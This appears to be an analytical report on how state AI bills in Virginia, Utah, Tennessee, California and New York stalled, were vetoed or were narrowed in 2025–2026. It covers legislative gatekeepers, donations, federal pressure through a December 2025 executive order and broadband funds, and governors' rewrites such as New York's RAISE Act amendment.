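That day the Assembly committee held another bill that had passed the Senate unanimously, SB 1106 by Senator Christopher Cabaldon. The Senate vote was 39–0, and the bill covers agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue complex goals and use other software on their own (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1106*, July 2026).

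Senators had not voted on that text. When they passed SB 1106 on May 19, it was a bill about data brokers, as FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026) records. Legislators changed its subject after it moved to the second chamber. A researcher who combined the official vote with the bill's final subject would count SB 1106 as an AI bill that passed one chamber unanimously and stalled in the other. But the 39–0 vote is not evidence of what senators thought of agentic AI. Researchers counting stalled AI bills therefore need to check which text each chamber voted on.

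### Virginia's bills held over to 2027

On March 2, 2026, the Virginia House's Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee took up two Senate bills and postponed them to the next year's session. SB 269, on mental health providers' use of AI, had passed the Senate 39–0, and SB 796, on minors and companion chatbots, had passed 39–1. The committee made both decisions by voice vote, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026), so there is no list of who favored the delay.

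Lack of time is a weaker explanation here than in South Carolina. The committee received SB 269 on February 6, and the session ended on March 14, according to the law firm Williams Mullen (2026). SB 796 arrived on February 24, which still left the committee more than two weeks to act.

Rivalry between the parties or the chambers doesn't explain the delay either. Tara Durant, a Republican senator, proposed SB 796. On February 9, the same committee had continued HB 635, a similar bill by Michelle Maldonado, by voice vote (PRIA (2026)). Maldonado is a Democratic member of the House, and the committee's chair, Cliff Hayes, is also a Democrat. HB 635 never left its first chamber, so it wasn't a stalled bill, but its treatment suggests that the committee's reservations were about regulating chatbots that year, whoever proposed it. VPM News (2026) reported that Maldonado blamed President Trump's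 executive order on state AI laws and that Hayes had set three tests AI bills had to pass.

Virginia's two-year cycle runs from an even year to an odd one, so both Senate bills remain with the House committee for 2027. The committee also recommended further study of the chatbot bills, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). South Carolina's S. 788 covered much the same subject as SB 269 and also passed unanimously, but its sponsors have to start over.

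A committee can use carryover to improve a bill or to kill it quietly, and the 2026 vote doesn't show which the members intended. Two California bills show that either outcome is possible. In August 2025, legislators there put off SB 833 and the bill on AI auditors until the next year, according to LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices*. A year later, the auditors bill got out of its fiscal committee on a 5–2 vote, but SB 833 did not, even though no legislator had voted against it on the floor or in the Assembly's privacy committee.

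## Pressure from companies and the federal government

People outside a legislature can stop a bill by persuading a gatekeeper to hold it. They usually make these requests privately, so the evidence comes mainly from research on political donations and from a few cases in 2026 in which reporters obtained the request.

### Why opponents go to one gatekeeper

Suppose 90 of a second chamber's 100 members would vote for an AI bill. An opponent would have to persuade 40 of them to vote publicly against a popular bill to defeat it on the floor, but could stop it earlier by persuading only the speaker, who wouldn't have to vote.

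An opponent who fails to persuade the speaker can try someone else. Suppose that after a bill crosses over, it needs the agreement of the chair of the committee that handles its subject, the chair of the committee that handles money, the speaker and the governor. If the opponent has a one-in-ten chance of persuading each to block it, and the four decide independently, the bill gets past all of them only about 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The opponent would therefore stop about a third of such bills. That share would be lower if the four think alike. If they always gave the same answer, the opponent would have only a one-in-ten chance of stopping the bill, much as Tsebelis's absorption rule implies.

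Opponents also have the advantage of defending the status quo. They can object for unrelated reasons, while supporters have to agree on one text. A company that wants an exemption and a budget chair who wants to save money will both be content if the bill fails.

Once a bill becomes law, its supporters have the advantage, because the same gatekeepers can then block a repeal. Supporters therefore need to pass a bill only once, so opponents have to stop it every year. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by automated systems in 2024, and legislators did not scale it back until 2026, as Brennen recounts.

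### Where interest groups send their money

Donors seem to understand this. Fouirnaies and Hall (2015), in *Understanding the Power of Majority-Party Leaders and Their Parties*, used campaign donations to estimate how much power speakers, senate presidents and majority leaders have in state legislatures. They reasoned that groups seeking access give more to people who can affect what the legislature does.

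The study's data cover 1990 to 2012. It compares the change in donations in districts whose legislator became a leader with the change over the same years in districts whose legislator did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between districts, such as wealth, and of changes that affect every district in a given year.

Becoming a leader raised donations from interest groups by about 84 percent, from roughly $60,000 to more than $100,000 in a typical district. Donors in every economic sector gave more, and the increase was especially large among the least ideological donors. Fouirnaies and Hall also cite research by Grimmer and Powell, who found that groups cut their donations to US House members who lost seats on important committees. The cuts were largest among groups whose business the committee oversaw, so becoming a committee chair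 probably raises donations too.

A donation shows that a group thinks a leader is worth courting, but not that the leader then did what the group wanted. Individual donors also increased their giving by about the same proportion as interest groups, and Fouirnaies and Hall think individuals give to leaders mostly because leaders represent the party. Groups may have given some of their extra money for the same reason, although the pattern across sectors suggests that access matters more. Donations also began to rise before legislators became leaders, which Fouirnaies and Hall attribute to groups cultivating the person next in line.

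Leaders attracted a smaller premium in states where the two parties' candidates were further apart. The estimated increase was about 146 percent in a state with average polarization and about 108 percent in a state one standard deviation above the average. Fouirnaies and Hall suggest that a leader has less to decide when the majority's members already agree. By this reasoning, a Republican leader's view of an AI bill should have mattered a lot in 2026, because Republican legislators were divided on AI. But their measure covers politics in general, so applying it to AI is a guess.

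The amount AI companies spend on state legislatures is harder to determine. PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) puts spending by technology companies and allied political committees at hundreds of millions of dollars, but that figure doesn't separate state legislatures from Congress or lobbying from elections. It is also a poor guide to the pressure on any one bill, since a phone call to a committee chair costs almost nothing. Companies don't oppose every bill, and some AI developers supported Illinois's SB 315, on frontier models.

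### The executive order of December 2025

The best-documented pressure in 2026 came from the White House. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. After failing to get *preemption* (federal law overriding state law) from Congress, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order instructs federal agencies but does not itself cancel any state law.

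*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) argues that fifty sets of state rules make compliance difficult, especially for startups. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until one exists, directs agencies to act against the state laws they consider most onerous. The only state law it names is Colorado's law on automated discrimination.

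| Instruction | Deadline | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general creates an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states | January 10 | Created January 9, but no lawsuits as the March deadlines approached |
| Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Still overdue in late April |
| Commerce Department denies leftover broadband money to states with listed laws | March 11 | States still awaiting rules in September |
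| Federal Trade Commission explains when its law overrides state rules on AI output | March 11 | Still overdue in late April |
| White House advisers draft a preemption proposal for Congress | None | Four-page framework released in March |

The task force had a reason to wait. Under the order, the Commerce Department was expected to identify laws first and refer them for lawsuits, according to *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the department had not published its list of laws by late April.

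The broadband threat concerns the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 to connect homes and businesses to the internet. About $21 billion was expected to remain after the government had approved every state's plan for building connections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. Under the order, states with listed laws should be ineligible for this leftover money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

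The limits of federal law may therefore matter a great deal. At a June hearing, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, argued that Congress never made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI. Arielle Roth, who heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that runs the program, replied that it had made "no final decision" on how to carry out the order (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)). Roth promised guidance on the leftover money by the end of the summer. The notice left most questions open, and in early September Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that further guidance would take longer. States were still waiting on September 30, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

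Beyond broadband, the order also directs every federal agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state would have to refrain from passing a conflicting AI law or agree not to enforce one while it received the money.

Nearly all the 2026 sessions took place before anyone knew which laws would count as onerous. A published list would have reassured legislators whose bills resembled nothing on it. Without one, any chair could reasonably fear that a bill would cost the state money. The order applies to laws, not bills, so a chair could avoid that risk by holding the bill.

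### How far the child safety exemption goes

The order's exemption for state laws that protect children is narrower than many people think. It applies only to the proposal to Congress, which must not recommend preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. The sections on lawsuits, the list of onerous laws and broadband money contain no such exemption. Under the order's wording, a state chatbot law to protect minors could still be listed as onerous.

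During the session, Michelle Maldonado, the Virginia delegate whose chatbot bill the House committee put off until 2027, first told VPM News that her bill was probably safe because it dealt with child safety. About a week later, she pointed out that the White House had objected to a Utah bill that also covered child safety.

### Utah's HB 286

The Utah bill was HB 286, sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative and former Google executive. It would have required frontier model developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers of chatbots that minors were likely to use would also have needed child protection plans. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and could not have punished employees for raising safety concerns. Penalties would have been up to $1 million for a first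 violation and up to $3 million for repeated ones.

Fiefia introduced the bill on January 20, 2026. A week later, a House committee voted 8–0, with two members not voting, to recommend an amended version (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). When the bill reached the House floor on February 5, Fiefia told members about a teenager who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, then moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means keeping it on the calendar without voting on it.

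On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's legislative leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It says the office is "categorically opposed" to the bill and calls it "unfixable," but gives no legal argument. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026).

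The White House memo can't have caused the bill's first delay, though phone calls from White House officials might have. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the memo a few days before Snider's motion. But the advocacy group Better Utah Institute's history of the bill shows it on the floor a week before the memo, and KUER also reported that it had been stuck since early February. Axios's *Scoop* (2026), published on February 15, reported that White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward, which puts the first calls shortly before the floor debate. Axios's source said the officials offered no changes that would have made the bill acceptable.

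In the terms of the earlier model, the White House wanted no state regulation of frontier models, so narrowing the bill could not have won it over. The memo may still have kept the bill from coming back to the floor. On March 2, House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill probably would not get a vote because it "went well beyond protecting kids" and lawmakers needed more time. The next day, Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore said the bill broke with Utah's practice of regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself (Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026)). The House returned the bill to its Rules Committee that day. When the session ended on March 6, the clerk filed it with the bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

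Both leaders may have meant what they said. Cullimore had sponsored most of Utah's earlier AI laws, which regulated particular uses. Melissa McKay, who campaigned for the bill, told Axios in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo had created enough confusion to doom the bill. Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns, so the memo probably influenced him even if he had doubts of his own.

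House leaders backed Fiefia's other AI bill that session, the chatbot bill HB 438, and it passed the House 68–1 on February 20, so they were not hostile to Fiefia or to all AI regulation. The White House memo did not mention HB 438, but the bill still failed on the Senate floor on March 5, three votes short of passing, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Utah's senators were willing to vote down a popular AI bill in public, so federal pressure was not the only obstacle to such bills.

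HB 286 is a poor example of the main puzzle. It never passed a chamber, so it did not stall in the sense used here. Its unanimous vote came from the eight committee members who voted, and how the full House would have voted is unknown. The case does show how few people an outside opponent needs to reach. The officials spoke to the sponsor and wrote to a few leaders, and no member had to vote against the bill.

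The bill stalled despite public support and the governor's sympathy. More than 90 percent of Utah voters supported each part of the bill in a January poll, according to results obtained by Deseret News. Republican Governor Spencer Cox said a week after the memo that AI regulation should be left to the states, but the bill never reached him.

### Bills that Republican states narrowed

White House officials also contacted lawmakers in Tennessee and Nebraska, with a different result. Republican bills in both states began as versions of the California and New York laws on frontier models. On April 9, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that sponsors had amended both bills to cover only chatbots.

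Senator Ken Yager, the sponsor of Tennessee's bill, was unusually open about the White House's role. He told a committee on April 7 that it had suggested the amendment in a phone call that morning, and assured members that the bill no longer regulated a company just for being a frontier developer. Some of Axios's sources called the White House's contacts inappropriate pressure, while a source familiar with the contacts described them as part of broader conversations about the president's priorities.

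These two cases fit the theory of narrowed bills better than Utah's does. The White House has no vote in Tennessee, but Yager seems to have treated it as a veto player and cut the bill until the White House no longer objected. In Utah, Fiefia also had a separate chatbot bill, so dropping frontier developers from HB 286 would have left little in it that he wasn't already proposing.

In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to the president to object that officials had pressed legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI bills. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who now heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, told Bloomberg Government that ordinary legislators believe in these bills, but that people at a "choke point", such as a governor or a speaker, get intimidated (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*,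 2026).

Carson's description of who can be pressured matches the research on donations. His account of motives is less certain because his main example, Florida's speaker, said he agreed with the White House.

### What the broadband money meant in Virginia

Democrats controlled Virginia's House and had no party reason to please the president, but their state had money at stake. The order threatened the leftover part of Virginia's BEAD allocation, which could exceed $800 million out of a total close to $1.5 billion. That money could pay for cellular service in areas without coverage, for example.

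Kira Allmann is the chief policy analyst of the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which does research for Virginia's legislators. She said in an interview for *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026) that most, and probably all, of the session's AI bills failed or were put off because of concern over the federal approach. She said the threat to BEAD money had "a dramatic chilling effect" and that the bills it affected included both chatbot bills, HB 635 and SB 796. The commission later studied both bills, so she had reason to know their history, and she has no obvious stake in which explanation is accepted.

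Virginia did enact HB 797, on independent checks of AI systems, so "probably all" is too strong. Cardinal News reported that legislators also voted unanimously for an AI safety advisory board and for adding AI fraud to the work of a state consumer office. Those measures give work to the state and place no obvious burden on AI developers, roughly as one would expect from a legislature trying to keep its laws off a list of onerous ones.

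Cliff Hayes, the Democratic chair of the House technology committee, would not advance an AI bill that conflicted with the state's data protection law, cost money that the budget didn't provide, or endangered the broadband funds. At a hearing on February 23, he cited the risk to the broadband funds when he postponed a bill on health insurers' use of AI. But he also told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, and that being first "is not always the greatest thing." He said that some of his own AI bills failed the same tests.

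In February, the insurance bill's sponsor, Democratic Senator Saddam Salim, called the concerns about federal funding real. But he later told Cardinal News that legislators were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving slowly. He doubted that his bills would have affected the funding, and thought the attorney general could have sued if they had.

Hayes had reason to take even an unlikely threat seriously. If a chatbot law had a 2 percent chance of costing Virginia $800 million, the expected loss would be $16 million. Waiting a year would not hurt the budget, but some of the children the bill was meant to protect might be harmed in the meantime. The governor's office was also weighing the threat. A spokesperson for Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, said the office was working with sponsors on AI bills to account for federal actions that put the broadband money at risk.

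Virginia's 2027 session will be a test, because the committee still has both SB 796 and SB 269. If the Commerce Department has published its list by then and the list includes nothing like these bills, the committee will have lost its main federal reason for holding them. If it holds them anyway, Salim's suspicion will look more plausible.

### Whether states passed fewer AI laws in 2026

Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, found that states enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 121 in the first half of 2025. The number of states that enacted at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Those that did averaged about 3.8 laws each, up from 3.1.

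Brennen thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states enacting AI laws, though he found no simple pattern in which states held back. Among states where one party held both legislative chambers and the governorship, 61 percent of Republican states and 69 percent of Democratic states had enacted AI laws.

The states without AI laws had more BEAD money on average, $921 million compared with $742 million for the states with them. Brennen expected that difference to shrink once California, which was still in session, passed its first AI law of the year. An average that depends so much on one state is weak evidence either way. His figures also appear to cover each state's whole BEAD allocation, but the order threatens only the leftover part. A better test would compare the leftover money with each state's budget, because $800 million matters more to a small state than to a large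 one.

The legislative calendar accounts for some of the decline. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years. If all four had enacted AI laws by July 2025, they would make up four of the ten missing states. At the 2025 average of 3.1 laws per state, they would also account for about 12 laws, the entire drop from 121 to 109. Timing could therefore explain the whole drop, but the four may have passed more or fewer laws than average.

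Comparing 2026 with 2024, another even-numbered year, would avoid the calendar problem but would not account for the growth in AI bills. Lawmakers seem to have introduced more of them in 2026 than in 2025, although the two totals come from trackers that count differently. If the increase is real, a smaller share of bills became law, since the number of laws stayed roughly level. Federal pressure could explain this, and so could a larger number of weak or duplicate bills.

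Ten of the 21 states without an AI law were still in session on July 1. Even if all ten had passed one, the total would have reached 39, short of the 46 states that enacted AI laws in 2025.

Counting laws also misses much of the effect of pressure. HB 286 adds nothing to the total, just as if Fiefia had never filed it. A frontier bill that its sponsor narrows to cover only chatbots, as in Tennessee, counts as one law if it passes, the same as the original would have.

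Changes in the kinds of laws are therefore more informative. Brennen found a shift toward child safety, data centers and consumer protection. The order told White House advisers to leave the first two out of their preemption proposal. Fourteen states with one-party governments, eight Republican and six Democratic, enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar, compared with two Democratic states in 2025. Legislators would probably have taken up both subjects anyway, since chatbot deaths and electricity prices were in the news, but Brennen suggests the order may have made these subjects feel safer than others.

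By July, only Illinois, where Democrats hold power, was close to enacting a frontier-model law with safety duties like those of California and New York. Republican bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska had died or lost their frontier provisions after contact from the White House. But in Connecticut, which Democrats also control, legislators enacted only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York laws, leaving out risk assessments and incident reports. Frontier bills can evidently be narrowed without White House pressure on a Republican sponsor.

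## How governors stop or rewrite AI bills

A governor who dislikes an AI bill can veto it, warn legislative leaders so that they never bring it to a vote, or offer to sign it only if legislators change the text.

Veto counts miss most of a governor's influence on AI bills, because they leave out bills that leaders dropped after a warning and bills that sponsors rewrote to get a signature. Presidents who use or threaten a veto win concessions more often than they kill bills, according to the political scientist Charles Cameron in *The Presidential Veto*. A successful warning can also hide the governor's role. In Connecticut, the Senate passed a broad AI bill, but House leaders did not call it for a vote after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, so it looks like any other bill that stalled in the second chamber.

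### Why overrides are rare

In a 100-member chamber where overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members, a bill that passed 60–40 needs seven of its opponents to change sides. Members of the governor's party also have to vote against their own governor on the record.

Legislatures in nine states overrode vetoes in the 2025–2026 sessions, by MultiState's count. Kentucky requires only a simple majority to override, so a governor there can do little more than make legislators vote again. Its Republican legislators overrode almost every veto by Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat. In Kansas, Republicans had a large enough majority to override about two-thirds of Democratic Governor Laura Kelly's vetoes. Of the ten states where governors vetoed the largest share of bills, only Kansas and Oklahoma had a successful override.

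The override rule should also affect how much a governor can get without using the veto. In *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success*, McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan (2018) compared governors' budget requests with what legislatures appropriated for fiscal years 1987 to 2011. They report evidence that governors have more influence where an override requires votes from a larger share of the legislature. Budgets suit this test because a governor's request shows in dollars what the governor wants before legislators act, whereas governors seldom publish anything so exact about an AI bill.

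Where an override takes a two-thirds vote, a sponsor who expects a veto has a reason to keep recruiting supporters after reaching half the chamber. A sponsor in Kentucky can stop at a bare majority because that is enough to override.

Party control matters too. In *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?*, Klarner and Karch studied 48 states from 1971 to 2002 and found that governors' formal powers, the party makeup of the legislature and the electoral cycle all affected vetoes, while governors' personal traits explained less. In 2025–2026, six of the ten states with the highest veto rates had one party in control of both chambers and the governorship. MultiState found this counterintuitive, but roughly three-quarters of states have one-party control, so six out of ten is, if anything, a little low. Governors have vetoed major AI bills under both one-party and divided control. California's governor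 vetoed a bill from his own party's legislators, and Virginia's vetoed one from a legislature that the other party controlled.

### California's SB 1047 and the bill that replaced it

SB 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of advanced AI models to write plans for preventing catastrophes and send them to the attorney general. The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they controlled caused harm. Developers would also have needed a way to shut those models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have provided oversight.

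The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024, according to California Compute. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the Assembly vote on August 28 as 41–9. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member Assembly, so Engadget may have taken its figure before every member had voted.

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. An override would have taken 27 votes in the Senate (California State Senate, 2024) and 54 in the Assembly. The Senate had passed the bill with more than 27 votes, but by Engadget's count, the Assembly vote fell short of 54.

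In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom called the bill well-intentioned but objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported Wiener's complaint that Newsom faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much.

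Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it targeted large models, is harder to accept because it applies equally to SB 53, Wiener's next frontier AI bill. He signed SB 53 in late September 2025, almost exactly a year after the veto. It also covers models according to the computing power used to train them, regardless of whether they are used somewhere risky, and its heaviest duties fall on the developers with the most revenue.

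The bigger difference was in what developers had to do. SB 53 requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown requirement and no Board of Frontier Models, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The cap was added late, since the penalty was still unspecified when a California State Assembly committee analyzed the bill in mid-2025.

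This is roughly what the earlier model of veto players predicts. Newsom's veto showed legislators that SB 1047 was outside the range he would accept, and the next bill, SB 53, was within it. AI companies also limited SB 53, which legislators changed significantly at their request, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, to advise him on better rules. The group's final report recommended third-party assessments of AI developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the final law, SB 53, does not require them.

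### Virginia's HB 2094

Michelle Maldonado's HB 2094 would have regulated automated decisions in areas such as housing, employment and health care. Companies that built or used "high-risk" systems would have had new duties from July 2026, and the attorney general could have sought penalties from those that failed to meet them.

Virginia's HB2094 barely passed, unlike most of the bills discussed so far. The House voted for it 51–47 on February 4, 2025, and the Senate passed an amended version 21–19 on February 19. The House accepted the changes the next day, 52–46, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094* (2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24, the last day he could act.

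Virginia requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). If 98 delegates had voted, as in February, supporters would have needed 66 votes in the House, 14 more than they had. They were six votes short in the Senate. The House sustained the veto on April 2.

Sponsors of Virginia's HB 2094 had already gone some way to satisfy business. Lawyers saw the bill as friendlier to companies than Colorado's law on automated discrimination, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* (2025). Governor Youngkin vetoed it anyway, calling it burdensome, especially for startups without large legal departments, and arguing that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and libel already protect consumers (Virginia Governor's Office, *Governor's Veto*,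 2025).

If Youngkin meant that last argument, he was close to opposing any new law, and he would probably have vetoed a narrower bill too. The concessions also lost the bill some natural allies, because consumer advocates thought it had too many loopholes to protect anyone, as EPIC explained in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025). A sponsor who narrows a bill for a governor who won't sign any version loses support without getting a law passed.

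### How New York changes a law it has just passed

New York's governor can offer to sign a bill if legislators promise to pass a second bill changing it, rather than accept the first as written or veto it. New Yorkers call the second bill a *chapter amendment* because each new law becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. The changes range from fixing a date to replacing most of the text.

The timing favors the governor. Legislators finish most of their work in June but don't have to send her the bills right away. Once a bill arrives, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it. Governors can ask legislators to hold a bill back, so negotiations often begin months after the vote, when most members have gone home.

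The arrangement depends on trust, because the original text becomes law when the governor signs, and she has only the leaders' word that they will amend it. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by a group that monitors New York's government, reports that after Democrats took the Senate from Republicans in the 2018 elections, the new majority still passed six amendments to laws from the year before. But all six original bills had passed unanimously or nearly so, so the Democrats gave up little by keeping the promise. Reinvent Albany knew of no governor who had signed an amendment that a previous governor had asked for.

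### The RAISE Act as passed and as rewritten

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier AI bill, on June 12, 2025. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats. Before it passed, they dropped an earlier version's requirement for yearly independent audits and its protections for employees who reported dangers. Bores said state labor law already covered most or all of those protections.

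The legislature delivered the bill to Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, on December 9 (Plural Policy, *S 6953*, 2025). That week she crossed out the whole text and replaced it with wording almost identical to California's SB 53, according to sources cited in Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState writes that she reportedly gave the sponsors a choice between California's law and a veto. The sponsors refused at first and the talks seemed stuck, but they reached a deal with her in time for her to sign the bill on December 19.

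Legislators introduced the promised amendment in January 2026. The Senate passed it on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). Hochul signed it on March 27. Under its own terms, the original act took effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it, so the stricter text was apparently New York law for eight days.

The table compares two New York State Senate texts, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which legislators passed in June, and its replacement, *S. 8828*.

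| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | All developers of frontier models, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Not specifically covered |
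| Scale of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
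| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who oversees it | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general suing for penalties |

The final law drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were, the changes that matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But legislators won some things back. Hochul's proposal gave companies 15 days to report an incident, and only once they were sure one had happened. The final law keeps the sponsors' 72-hour deadline, which starts when a company has good reason to believe there has been an incident. Large developers must also send the new office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and pay for the office's work.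 Gounardes called the law "the strongest law in the country," according to City & State.

The 72-hour deadline is less of a victory than it looks, because the final law counts fewer events as incidents. Under the June text, a company had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, if the theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under the final text, a company has to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, even if the stolen model is its most capable.

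Commentators disagree about how much the revenue threshold matters. City & State notes that some AI companies raise billions from investors while earning little, and that Chinese developers tend to have lower revenues. MultiState thinks that both versions cover the most advanced developers. Both views can be right, because a developer below $500 million still has to publish basic information about its models and report incidents. But the section on civil penalties names only large developers, so it's unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored those duties.

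Hochul could not dictate the terms as an agenda setter would. She started with California's text and ended somewhere between it and the sponsors' bill, probably partly because legislators had to pass the amendment. A veto would also have been awkward for a governor who wanted to be seen as tough on AI companies, and the sponsors may have known it.

### Whether an expected veto makes a yes vote easier

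A legislator who privately opposes a bill can vote for it and rely on the governor to stop it, just as she can rely on the other chamber. The senator in the earlier example votes yes if the bill has less than a 20 percent chance of becoming law. If the second chamber is sure to pass the bill, the governor is 90 percent likely to veto it, and an override has no chance, then the bill has a 10 percent chance of becoming law and she votes yes.

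HB 2094 is some evidence that an expected veto doesn't produce lopsided votes by itself, at least on a subject that already divides the chamber. If Virginia's legislators expected a Republican governor to veto a Democratic bill on business regulation, they could vote for it with little risk, yet 47 delegates and 19 senators voted no. Those who voted no may not have wanted to support the bill, or they may have wanted to back the governor.

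Events in Virginia a year later point the other way. In 2025, the House passed a broad AI bill that the governor was likely to veto. In 2026, with a Democrat in the governor's office, a House committee put off even the narrower chatbot bills. This would fit leaders who feel free to pass bills that won't become law and grow cautious when a bill might. But the president's executive order came between the two sessions and put the state's broadband money at risk, so these bills alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

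Override votes would be a better test, because the same members vote again on the same text and this time a yes vote could make it law. Support should fall on the second vote if some members had voted yes while privately opposing the bill, and hold if sponsors had built a large majority to protect against a veto. Members of the governor's party might switch out of loyalty, so the other party's votes would be better evidence. AI bills have produced too few override votes to run this test, and HB 2094 would be a poor first case because it never had a large majority.

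Voting freely may be easiest in New York, where a member can support a strict bill in June and leave the governor to soften it in December. Comparing the June vote on the RAISE Act with the 2026 votes on the amendment wouldn't show how many members did this, because even those who wanted the strict text had a good reason to vote for the amendment. Their leaders had promised it and would need Hochul's signature on other bills. Finding legislators who voted for the act and then privately urged Hochul to weaken it would be better evidence.

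### Workable laws or private bargains

Governors defend these interventions partly by criticizing how the bills are drafted. Hochul wrote that the RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Her objection had some basis, since the June text banned releases that would create an "unreasonable" risk without defining the word and required "appropriate" safeguards without saying what they were. The final text lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety plan has to cover. But cutting the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million and dropping the ban instead of defining its terms were policy choices that vague wording can't explain.

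Consistency between states is a stronger argument. A company that releases one model everywhere would rather follow one set of rules, and the industry group Tech:NYC praised Hochul for reducing "patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). But the RAISE Act and SB 53 still differ on reporting deadlines, fees and whistleblowers. The benefit also depends on which text becomes the common one. Hochul chose the one that AI companies had been urging New York to copy, so New York largely adopted a compromise that its own legislators had no part in. Bores, however, argued that the deal had shown SB 53 to be a first step rather than a limit.

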